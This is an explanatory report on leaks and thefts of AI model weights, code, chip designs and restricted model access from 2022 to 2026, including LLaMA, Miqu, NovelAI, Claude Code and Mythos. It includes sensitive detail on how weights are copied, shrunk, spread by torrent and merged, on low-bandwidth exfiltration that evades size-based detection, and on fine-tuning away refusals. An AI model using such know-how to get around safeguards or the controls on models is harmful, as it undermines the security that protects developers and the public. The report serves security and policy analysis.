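# Documented leaks and thefts of AI model weights and trade secrets

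## What AI companies hold that can be leaked or stolen

Most of what an AI company owns is information: the trained models it sells, the software around them, and the knowledge of how to build the next one. Since 2022, several of these companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic, have lost some of that information or found outsiders using it without permission. Intruders caused some of the losses, and employees, customers and suppliers caused others. One company published its own code by mistake.

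The cases involve four kinds of asset: model weights, source code, designs and methods, and access to a model that its maker has restricted. What the recipient gains varies widely. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can keep using them whatever the maker does, while a borrowed password works only until someone changes it.

### Model weights

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, then repeatedly multiplies and adds them to predict what text comes next. The values it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. Training gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, and produces a file of numbers that holds nearly everything the model can do. Some companies let anyone download this file, and their models are called open-weight. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service.

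Whoever has the weights file can run the model without its maker. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, the holder needs only two other things. One is the model's architecture, or the layout of the network, which a skilled person might infer from the weights. The other is computing power, which RAND said cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) for the large models of the time. No company then watches the requests, and the holder can train the model a little further to remove its refusals. The file does not give the holder the means to make a successor, since it contains neither the training data nor the know-how of the people who built the model. However, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

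The file is small compared with the effort that went into it. Take the largest version of LLaMA, a model that Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023 and that reached the general public within days. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, give its size as 65.2 billion parameters. Developers conventionally store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so:

- 65.2 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 130 gigabytes (GB)
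- 130 GB × 8 bits per byte ≈ 1,040 gigabits
- 1,040 gigabits ÷ 100 megabits per second ≈ 10,400 seconds, or just under three hours

A connection of 100 megabits a second is ordinary home broadband. Meta, by contrast, needed 2,048 specialised chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) for about 21 days to train the model, or roughly 118 years of work for a single chip. The training text took up about 4.7 terabytes, some 36 times as much as the weights.

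Later models are bigger. Intel's *What Are the Space Requirements for Large Language Model (LLM)?* lists about 1,342 GB for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, which would take 30 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. RAND estimated that frontier weights were already terabytes in size, and reckoned that this makes theft easier to notice or prevent. Size does seem to help, but a connection ten times faster would cut the 30 hours to three.

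### Quantisation

Someone who copies the weights can also shrink the file by quantising it, which means storing each weight at lower precision. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so a 4-bit format has to round heavily. A common method divides the weights into small blocks, picks a step size to suit each block, and records each weight as a whole number of steps. With a step of 0.02, it records a weight of 0.0537 as 3, which the program running the model reads back as 0.06.

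At 4 bits (half a byte) each, LLaMA's 65.2 billion parameters take up about 33 GB, which would take about 43 minutes to download on the same connection. Real files are somewhat larger because they also store the step sizes. llama.cpp's *quantize*, a guide to a free program that runs models on ordinary computers, lists 120 GB for the original 65-billion-parameter model and 38.5 GB for the 4-bit version (it uses slightly larger binary units, which is why it lists 120 GB rather than 130). The smaller file also needs less memory, since the program loads the whole model. The GPUs that trained LLaMA had 80 GB of memory each, so the original file would need two of them, while the 4-bit file fits on one. *QTALE* (2026), a paper on running models more efficiently, notes that quantisation does not reduce the number of calculations.

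The rounding usually reduces a model's ability only a little if the method is chosen with care. In older measurements reported in llama.cpp's guide, a 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a score for how badly it predicts text, rises from 5.91 at 16 bits to 6.16 at 4 bits. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that 8-bit versions mostly stayed within 2.5% of full accuracy, while losses at 4 bits depended on the method and the task. But the number of bits alone does not determine the loss. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 on patient records. At 4 bits, its score fell from 95.3% to 92.1% and its memory use fell from 148 GB to 54 GB. At 8 bits, which should do less damage, it scored only 65.1%. The difference probably comes from the conversion scheme and how well it suits the particular model.

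A model compressed much more heavily can still be useful. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, compared a 27-billion-parameter model with a one-bit version of itself on four sets of programming problems. The one-bit version used less than a tenth of the memory. When it had two to four attempts at each problem and automatic tests picked the best one, it matched the full model's single-attempt performance. This result depends on having a way to check answers, which many tasks other than programming lack.

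Leaked weights may already be compressed. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model known as Miqu. The chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed on the social network X that it was a quantised copy of one of the company's models, according to VentureBeat.

### Source code

Source code is the text programmers write for computers to execute. An AI company has code for training models, for serving them to customers, and for the products it builds on them. Each kind reveals something different if it leaks, and none contains the weights.

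The best-known example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose source code the company accidentally published in March 2026. A security specialist quoted in CPO Magazine estimated that the leak exposed about 512,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Analysts found about 40 tools that the assistant needs permission to use, and switches for 44 unreleased features. The Decoder judged that competitors now had a blueprint for the product, and CPO Magazine warned that attackers might search the code for weaknesses. But the code covers only what Anthropic built around its model, so anyone who copies it still needs a model to connect it to. The leak exposed no client data, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026), an entry in a public incident database.

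Code and weights together are worth more than either alone, because the code shows how to run the model. Both leaked in 2022 from NovelAI, a service that generates stories and images. Its developer, Anlatan (2022), sent the code-hosting site GitHub a takedown notice (a copyright demand that a website remove a copy), complaining that a user was distributing "our model and development code".

### Designs and methods

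Trade secrets are the broadest category. They include chip and data-centre designs, training recipes, training data, and the internal discussions in which staff develop them. This material helps a rival build its own technology but does not give it a finished model, so the rival still needs money, chips and engineers.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, involved hardware designs. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a jury found in January 2026 that Ding had stolen trade secrets about the machinery Google uses to train and run large models. A judge later set aside the espionage counts. Ding took more than two thousand pages, which described Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Someone who read those pages would learn how Google solved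 several hard engineering problems but would still lack the chips and a factory to make them.

A training recipe is the set of choices that turns computing power into a good model. Meta published much of the recipe for LLaMA. Touvron and colleagues drew 67% of the training text from one large crawl of the web and 4.5% each from sources such as Wikipedia and books. They also listed the number of layers in the network, the amount of text per training step and the size of the adjustments to the weights. These details fit on a page or two, so an employee can remember a recipe that a company keeps secret.

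Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call techniques of this kind "algorithmic insights" and consider them harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The methods are also valuable, because better algorithms reduce the computing power a model needs. The same researchers report that the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 because of such improvements. On that trend, a rival two years behind on methods would need about eight times as much computing power for the same result.

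Companies have less exclusive control over training data, RAND notes, because they often collect it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Some companies also commission data, and the suppliers then learn what those companies are trying to teach their models. Hackers obtained information about Anthropic's practices from Mercor, a start-up that provides such services, according to Fortune (2026).

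### Access to a restricted model

A company can let outsiders use a model without giving them any of its files. Users send requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), and receive the model's answers. In an October 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI described this arrangement as its way of keeping control of weights and source code while letting others use its most capable models.

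Unauthorised access lets someone use a model, which matters when its maker has restricted it because of what it can do. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. A small group of unauthorised users had access on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Exposed credentials can also let people in. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI had exposed, in public code, a key to several unreleased versions of its Grok model.

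Access is weaker than possession because the user cannot inspect or alter the weights, and the maker can record requests and end the arrangement. The leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) stressed this difference in a letter to Meta about LLaMA. They argued that a company can update and control a central service in response to abuse, while a released model will always be available to people who mean harm. But the maker has to notice an intruder before it can cut off access. According to Bloomberg's report, as Fortune summarised it, the Mythos group was still using the model about two weeks after it got in. Fortune also reported that the group had guessed the model's location with the help of information from the Mercor hack, so one kind of loss can lead to another.

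AI companies also object to distillation, which requires only ordinary access to a model. A developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers to imitate its behaviour, whereas someone who takes the weights has the original model itself. Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of distilling its models through large networks of accounts, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).

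### Leak, theft, unauthorised access and trade secrets

News reports use "leak", "theft" and "unauthorised access" loosely. In this report, a leak is confidential material reaching the public, whether by accident or on purpose. Theft is taking confidential material without permission, usually for private use. Unauthorised access is using a model or system without permission, whether or not anything is copied. One incident can involve more than one of these, as when an intruder steals a file and then posts it. People can also disagree about which label applies. Meta called LLaMA's spread a leak, but the senators put the word in quotation marks because Meta had handed out the file with what they considered minimal protection.

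Under American law, the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) allow nearly any business, scientific, technical or engineering information, stored in any form, to count as a trade secret. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, lists actual secrecy as a separate, third requirement and adds that facts an employee has merely memorised may qualify.

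Weights, code and chip designs can all meet this definition. Merely using a model fits it less well, because the user may learn nothing secret. Reasonable measures need not amount to perfect security, but the condition can be harder to meet for a company that shared its files freely. Mistral's chief executive, for example, said the company had distributed the model behind Miqu "quite openly".

Under the statute, liability also depends on how a person obtained the secret. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. Distillation is hard to classify because learning from a product's answers looks much like reverse engineering, while opening accounts under false names looks like misrepresentation. Under a separate rule for accidents, a person who knows that a trade secret reached them by mistake can still be liable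 for using it. It is doubtful whether this rule helps the owner of code that thousands of strangers have already copied, since the code may no longer be secret.

### The main cases, 2022 to 2026

In July 2024, The New York Times disclosed the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. xAI made its accusations against its former engineer Xuechen Li in a lawsuit. In October 2026, TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. The same month, eSecurity Planet reported that Cathedral, a security start-up, had entered Anthropic's business systems. SOURCE // NEWS's *Anthropic's Tumultuous Week* credits the security researcher Chaofan Shou with discovering the Claude Code leak. In the cases below, "alleged" describes claims by a company or prosecutors that no court has confirmed.

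| Date | Company | Asset | Route | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Google (Ding) | Designs for chips, network cards and data-centre software | Employee's uploads to a personal account | Indictment, March 2024 |
| October 2022 | NovelAI | Weights and source code | Outside intrusion | Files appeared online |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Internal discussions | Outside intrusion into a staff forum | New York Times report, July 2024 |
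| March 2023 | Meta (LLaMA) | Weights | Onward sharing after release to approved researchers | Files appeared online |
| January 2024 | Mistral (Miqu) | Quantised weights | Employee of a customer | Files appeared online; chief executive confirmed the source |
| July 2025 | xAI (Li) | Confidential files on Grok (alleged) | Copying by a departing engineer (alleged) | xAI's lawsuit, August 2025 |
| By April 2026 | Mercor | Information about Anthropic's practices | Outside intrusion | Press reports |
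| March 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Code) | Source code | Packaging error | Outside researcher noticed it |
| April 2026 | Anthropic (Mythos) | Access to a restricted model | A supplier's systems | Bloomberg report |
| October 2026 | OpenAI (recording device) | Executives' conversations (alleged) | Device hidden by an employee (alleged) | Engineer's arrest |
| October 2026 | Anthropic (Cathedral) | Business records and internal messages | Third-party software | Cathedral's announcement; Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion |

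## Three readings of the record

People who follow these incidents disagree about what they show. Some think that AI companies' security is too weak to stop a capable state from taking the weights of a leading model, and that one may already have done so. Others think that the companies have protected their most important assets. Intruders, employees and suppliers have exposed a good deal, but nobody has publicly shown that anyone stole the weights of a closed frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) from the company that built it. Still others think that secrecy gives companies little advantage, because rivals soon match any model and employees take their know-how with them when they leave. Several of the writers discussed below hold parts of more than one view.

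### Laboratory security is far below the threat

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights gives a measured version of this view. Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists. They concluded that if AI becomes much more capable within a few years, protecting it will take far more investment than companies were on course to make, and that the work had to start at once. They were worried partly because a company plans its security around its own losses, while the theft of a very capable model could harm everyone else. RAND therefore set out five security levels, matched to increasingly capable attackers, so that outsiders could ask which attackers a company was ready for.

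Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, was much blunter. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the leading laboratories "treat security as an afterthought". He expected AI to become decisive in military competition, and he expected foreign intelligence services to spend billions of dollars trying to obtain it.

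Aschenbrenner considered methods more important than weights, at least for the time being. He thought stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would not have helped China much, but the methods for its successors were already circulating at parties in San Francisco. He put algorithmic progress at half an order of magnitude a year, so a year of new methods would have the same effect as increasing computing power about 3.2 times (10^0.5). He guessed that American export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs about threefold, so a year of leaked methods would offset the effect of the controls.

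Aschenbrenner also responded to the objection that strict security would slow research. He argued that a laboratory that accepts a 10% slowdown on its own loses ground to its competitors, so none volunteers. If all of them accepted it, the United States would keep a lead that grows at 90% of the old speed, instead of having no lead. This argument works only if lax security gives away nearly everything, which is disputed. Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a window that closed in June 2026. Nothing public confirms that they did, although a method shared in conversation would leave little trace.

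Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI make the boldest claims. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they drew on more than 100 interviews and judged that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. They advised the government to assume that China already knew all of the laboratories' algorithmic secrets. They also reported that insiders in an earlier investigation, between 2022 and early 2024, had described states regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

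If that last claim is true, it settles the argument, but the sources are anonymous and Harris and Harris published no proof. In support, they cite public incidents such as the phishing of OpenAI employees, the case of Google engineer Linwei Ding, and Chinese hackers' theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key. These show that Chinese hackers and a Google insider targeted American technology companies, but none of them is a theft of a frontier model's weights.

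*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which China steals the most advanced American model in early 2027. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading company worked with its weights, and that about 0.5% of staff with access to secrets, or about five of those employees, were leaking them to the other side. He based this rate on spies in the Manhattan Project. He also polled people at AI security workshops, who largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most, so the poll is better evidence of what specialists fear than of what will happen.

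Like Aschenbrenner, Dean thinks methods are harder to protect than weights. He reckons that a spy needs only about one kilobyte a month of the most useful information, against two terabytes for a set of weights. (He calls this a difference of about a million times, but his figures give two billion.)

Later writers have extended the worry to unreleased models. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, which Acharya and Delaney wrote after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, called these models "a serious, overlooked vulnerability" because dangerous abilities appear in them first. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways of obtaining a company's methods. Their experts rated human routes, such as coaxing information out of staff, as highly feasible even for amateurs. Anthropic now wants legal security requirements for weights as part of a policy framework, according to The Decoder's *Dario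 Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

### The core has held

The known incidents look less dire than these forecasts. The outsiders who got into OpenAI's staff forum, Mercor, Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's business systems exposed real failures, but they are not known to have reached the weights in any of these cases.

By early December 2026, no theft of a closed frontier model from its developer's own systems had become public. RAND counted one known case by 2024, "and arguably two", in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked permanently. It was referring to LLaMA and Miqu, which Meta and Mistral had already given to outsiders. Intruders took weights from NovelAI itself, but NovelAI was a small start-up, not a frontier laboratory.

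AI companies have the most obvious interest in this reading, and they tend to express it in responses to particular incidents. It also fits their lobbying. In July 2026, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how to stop authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States in AI. Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He did not ask for measures against weight theft. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic asked for rules on weight security elsewhere, but it suggests that the company considers other routes more pressing.

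The weights might also stay safe for a technical reason, even if everything around them leaks. RAND points out that most people who work with a model need its answers, not the file, so staff can use software that runs the model without letting them copy it. Even the pessimists concede some progress. Harris and Harris said most American frontier laboratories had improved their security since 2024, though not enough. Dean thought Google might already be able to protect its weights from criminal groups and insiders, if not from states.

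How reassuring this is depends on whether a theft would have come to light. Size offers limited protection, because moving Dean's two terabytes out over a month would take only about 6 megabits a second, a small fraction of an ordinary home connection. Detection therefore depends on a company watching its outgoing traffic closely. The company also holds the evidence and can decide whether to publish it. The New York Times revealed the intrusion at OpenAI more than a year after it happened. The lack of a publicly known theft therefore falls well short of showing that none occurred, especially when a spy agency would want to keep its access.

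### Secrecy buys little

In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the risk of theft as a reason for open-source AI. He agreed that models are easy to steal and concluded that keeping them closed would not stop hostile states from getting them. Closed models, he argued, would mainly shut out start-ups, universities and small businesses, which lack the means to steal them. A leaked Google memo had argued a year earlier that Google had no lasting advantage over open models.

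Meta has since wavered on open models. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* (Bellan, 2025) reported the first retreat in July 2025, and over the following year the company mixed open and closed releases. In August 2026 it promoted open models again with a small open model and another long essay. In the essay, quoted in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026), Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

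In October Meta released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.6 terabytes, nearly as much as the file that Dean imagined China stealing. Meta's position also makes business sense, because a company that is behind its competitors gives up less by publishing its weights. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

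Many other companies share Meta's view. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and many smaller firms signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026. It argues that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that open models let many more people find flaws and build defences. But the letter also describes unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models as a legitimate concern. Both OpenAI and Google generally keep their own best models closed.

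The case against secrecy is stronger for methods than for weights, and much of the evidence comes from the people most worried about theft. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Dean thought that around 1,000 employees at a leading company could probably reproduce its secrets from memory. Harris and Harris take this as a reason to vet staff and limit what each person knows. A sceptic can just as easily conclude that no security measure will protect methods for long, because companies cannot stop people from changing jobs and taking what they remember with them.

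Rivals can also develop techniques independently. The Chinese company DeepSeek built models that competed with leading American ones on several tests, reportedly with a tenth of the computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this partly to new algorithms, and DeepSeek published several of its techniques. The work cost more than headlines suggested. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some insights stay valuable for years and others for only weeks, so a general claim that secrets expire quickly is too simple.

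Distillation is another way to catch up without stealing a file. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that in February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence of systematic campaigns by Chinese companies to extract their models' abilities. Anthropic's Amodei thinks the practice can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. A gap of a few months may not matter to someone selling a chatbot, but Aschenbrenner thought the difference between a lead of one or two years and a lead of one or two months would decide whether the leader had time to make very powerful systems safe.

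Heavy secrecy also has drawbacks. At the highest levels of protection described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, researchers would work in isolated facilities, undergo government-style vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post by a writer who thinks companies are a long way from stopping states, warns that state-proof security would also slow safety research a lot. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply from July 2024, objects to treating AI as a matter of national security at all, on the grounds that this makes a dangerous race more likely. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, takes a middle position. He finds that export controls and similar tools can buy time but may not contain AI permanently, and that controlling whatever turns a model into harm matters more in the long run.

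The best reply to all this is that a leak is permanent while models keep improving. Amodei accepts many of the open letter's points about competition and customers' control, but doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The leaks so far may have done little damage because the leaked models could not do much, and that reason would not apply to a more capable model.

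### Where the three readings part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions of fact, and the cases bear on some of them better than others.

- How fast does lost material spread? If copies multiply within hours, takedown notices arrive too late and only prevention works.
- What did intruders actually reach? A chat forum may be a dead end, or it may contain the methods that Aschenbrenner considers more valuable than weights.
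- How do companies catch insiders? An employee who copies thousands of files leaves records. If those are the only insiders who get caught, the cases say little about people who memorise a recipe or take a photograph.
- Does punishment deter anyone? A court can reach an engineer who lives in California, but it has much less hold over a foreign intelligence service.
- What was the material worth to whoever got it? Even a set of weights, which works at once, ages as better models appear.
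- How much has nobody seen? People who think the core has held need undetected thefts to be rare, and people who think states are already inside need them to be common. Neither can show it from public cases alone.

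## How fast leaked weights and code spread

The LLaMA leak of March 2023 is the best-documented leak of a model's weights, because some of the people who spread the files wrote about it at the time. Meta had announced the model on 24 February. Anyone could read the research paper, but researchers had to request the weights through an online form, and Meta decided each request case by case. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, applicants could come from academia, government, civil society or industrial research laboratories, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta sent each successful applicant a download link.

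The restriction held for about a week. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent (a shared download) of LLaMA on the anonymous message board 4chan at around 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday 2 March. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date the post to Friday 3 March. Time zones probably do not explain the difference, since 9:45 pm in India was Thursday morning in New York.

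The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who had access to the official version, compared it with the leaked files for The Verge and found that they matched. Meta would not answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from.

Somebody also advertised the torrent on Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, in a proposed change to the project (a "pull request"). Anyone can propose a change to a public project there, and other visitors can read the proposal before the owner accepts or rejects it. The proposer offered to "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and put the torrent next to Meta's application form. A second proposal linked to another set of the weights.

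### One weekend of copying

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, described that weekend in an interview with The Verge and later published the transcript. He began downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and found the leaker's personal download link from Meta in one of the files that had already arrived. The link still worked and delivered the files at 220 megabytes a second, so Presser was trying the model within about half an hour. He told his followers on Twitter, and Meta closed the link within two hours.

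Closing the link delayed the spread by about an hour and a half. Around two in the morning, Presser copied the whole set to a commercial storage service that did not charge for downloads. Most such services charge for each gigabyte downloaded, which makes a large model expensive to give away. Presser's second announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model, but nobody has an actual count.

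Within two days of the leak, anyone with a fast connection could download all four sizes of LLaMA in an evening. According to Presser's notes on GitHub, the files totalled 235 gigabytes, and his mirror delivered them to a server in Chicago in 98 minutes. The torrent would have taken about six hours at its 4 March speed.

Meta could probably have identified the leaker. Presser thought that the company had generated a separate link for each approved applicant and could look up the one in the torrent. He doubted that the leaker was a Meta employee. Analytics India Magazine also noted the identifying code and said that Meta had not visibly acted on it in the first few days.

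### Why nobody can recall a torrent

An ordinary download comes from one computer, and whoever controls that computer can stop it, as Meta did with the link. BitTorrent, the system behind torrents, works differently:

1. The person who starts a torrent divides the file into small pieces and computes a hash for each one. A hash is a short code that comes out differently if anything in the piece changes.
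2. A newcomer's program finds other people who have pieces and fetches different pieces from different people.
3. The program checks each piece against its hash and throws away any that do not match.
4. It passes on the pieces it already has while it is still collecting the rest.
5. Once it has every piece, it can supply the whole file, and the person who started the torrent can leave.

A newcomer can start downloading with a link short enough to fit in a chat message. The hashes also let people check the files without trusting whoever sent them. Presser used them to check his mirror. A torrent program immediately accepted his files as complete, which showed that they were identical to the ones on 4chan.

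Copies can multiply quickly under this arrangement. If everyone who has the full set passes on one more copy every six hours, roughly the time Presser calculated, the number of copies doubles four times a day. One copy becomes 16 after one day, 256 after two and 4,096 after three. Real torrents are less regular, since many people stop sharing once they have the full set and others share with dozens of people at once.

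To undo this, the owner would have to find everyone with a full copy and persuade each of them to delete it. If each person independently agrees with a probability of 90%, which is generous, the chance that every copy disappears is 81% with two holders (0.9²), about 12% with 20 (0.9²⁰), and about 0.003% with 100. This also assumes that the owner can find every holder, but a person who has finished downloading can disconnect, keep the file on a disk, and start sharing it again years later.

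Presser correctly predicted in his notes that "the torrent isn't going anywhere." In November 2024, some 20 months after the leak, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, still hosted the smallest LLaMA in a converted format. The page, *LLaMA-7B-HF* by Neko-Institute-of-Science, also listed a torrent of all four sizes.

### From file to working model

At first, most people could not run LLaMA, so a copy was of little use to them. The smallest version needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Analytics India Magazine, far more than most home computers have. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that hardware would be the main limit on what people could do with the model.

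That limit weakened within days. Over the first weekend, users stored the weights at lower precision and got the smallest model running on a single mid-range gaming card. One person ran it on an ordinary desktop processor, without a graphics card, at several words a second. By 5 March a user had the largest version running on one rented data-centre chip for about $1.50 an hour, according to a comment that Presser copied into his notes.

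Know-how spread with the files. Early users complained that LLaMA wrote badly, and Presser traced this to the settings in Meta's sample program, which made the model too random and did nothing to stop it from repeating itself. He published better settings on 7 March. He compared outputs by eye and was clearly enthusiastic about the model, so his verdict that it came close to GPT-3 deserves some caution, but others could easily try his settings.

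On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on ordinary computers. It attracted many contributors, and by 5 April Justine Tunney (2023) was describing a redesigned way of loading the weights that shortened the wait for users. She told newcomers to ask Meta for access, so at least some people building tools for LLaMA did not want to rely on the leaked copies, although the tools worked equally well with leaked or official ones.

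### Meta's takedown notices

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it still thought its way of releasing the model struck the right balance. It also said it would continue its open research, according to Fortune (2023).

Meanwhile, the company started sending takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law. A website that receives a notice usually removes the page to avoid being sued, and no judge reviews the claim first. The user who posted the page can reply with a counter-notice, and the website normally restores the page after 10 to 14 working days unless the copyright owner goes to court.

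Vice reported an early removal request in the week after the leak. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, shared a staff message about a user's copy that Meta wanted removed, and warned people not to upload the weights. Meta's agent dated the notice against Presser 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared according to The Verge, and GitHub acted on it the next day.

Meta's notice named one repository (a project's collection of files), but GitHub disabled 403. GitHub calls a user's copy of somebody else's repository a fork and keeps it linked to the original in a network. In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub announced that owners would have to investigate and name every fork they objected to, because forks can differ a good deal from the original. But if a network has more than 100 repositories and the owner states that all or most of the forks infringe as much as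 the original does, GitHub can disable the whole network. Meta's notice, published by GitHub (2023), included that statement.

The 403 removals did little to contain the leak. Presser's repository contained a short download program and his notes, while the weights were on a storage service and the computers of everyone using the torrent. GitHub was therefore removing pointers to the files. Takedown notices work on companies that run websites and want to obey the law, but a torrent can operate without such a company.

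Meta's copyright claim was also uncertain, because copyright protects what people create and a training program sets a model's weights automatically. Opponents of the notice argued that a network trained on public text holds facts and statistical patterns, which nobody can own, and that its weights are functional rather than expressive. Meta could answer that its engineers made many choices in selecting the data and designing the model. The dispute seems never to have reached a court. Presser's repository was readable on GitHub again by November 2025.

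### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the leaders of the Senate's subcommittee on technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. Hawley's office reproduced the letter in full in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). Most of it is about whether Meta should have foreseen the leak, and the senators thought it should have. They wrote that the torrent had appeared regrettably "but predictably", and that Meta seemed not to have meaningfully assessed the risks before the release.

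They gave Meta nine days to answer nine sets of questions. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, and what measures it had to stop them from passing the files on. They also asked what Meta had done since to track the copies, including any takedown notices, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through an API or in its own restricted environment instead of giving them the files.

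Every researcher Meta approved had a complete copy of the weights, so their secrecy depended on the least careful recipient. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking, the probability that none of 100 recipients leaked would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Meta's paperwork could lower each person's chance of leaking, but approving more people would raise the overall risk again.

The senators acknowledged in their letter that open research lets outside experts inspect models and find flaws. Biderman told The Verge that leaks like LLaMA's make companies less willing to share models with academics in good faith. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who went looking for it.

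### NovelAI's weights and the merged models

NovelAI's image model spread in the same way before LLaMA did. In early October 2022, days after NovelAI launched its image generator, an intruder got into the company's private repositories and took both code and weights. The files were soon circulating as a torrent. The company's owner, Anlatan, sent GitHub the takedown notice quoted earlier, but that notice could not remove the torrent, just as Meta's could not remove LLaMA's.

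NovelAI's image model was easier to use than LLaMA. The company had built it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model that hobbyists had been running at home since August 2022. The leaked weights had the same layout as Stable Diffusion's, so people could load them into programs they already had.

Hobbyists could also merge them with other models. In the simplest kind of merge, a program takes two models with the same layout and averages them, weight by weight:

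new weight = *a* × (weight in model A) + (1 − *a*) × (weight in model B)

With *a* set to 0.7, weights of 0.50 in the first model and 0.10 in the second combine to 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38. This works when both models descend from the same original, because their weights are similar enough for the average to make sense. The result often combines the styles of both models. Averaging takes minutes on a home computer and needs no training data.

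Many hobbyist image models came to contain NovelAI's weights this way, and people then merged those models together. If a model is 30% NovelAI and somebody blends it half and half with an unrelated one, the share falls to 15%. Every weight in the new file differs from the original, so a website that searches for exact copies will not find it. The person who made the latest blend may not know what went into the earlier models. A takedown notice has to identify a specific work and its location, and after a few rounds of merging it is hard to say which files still count as the stolen model.

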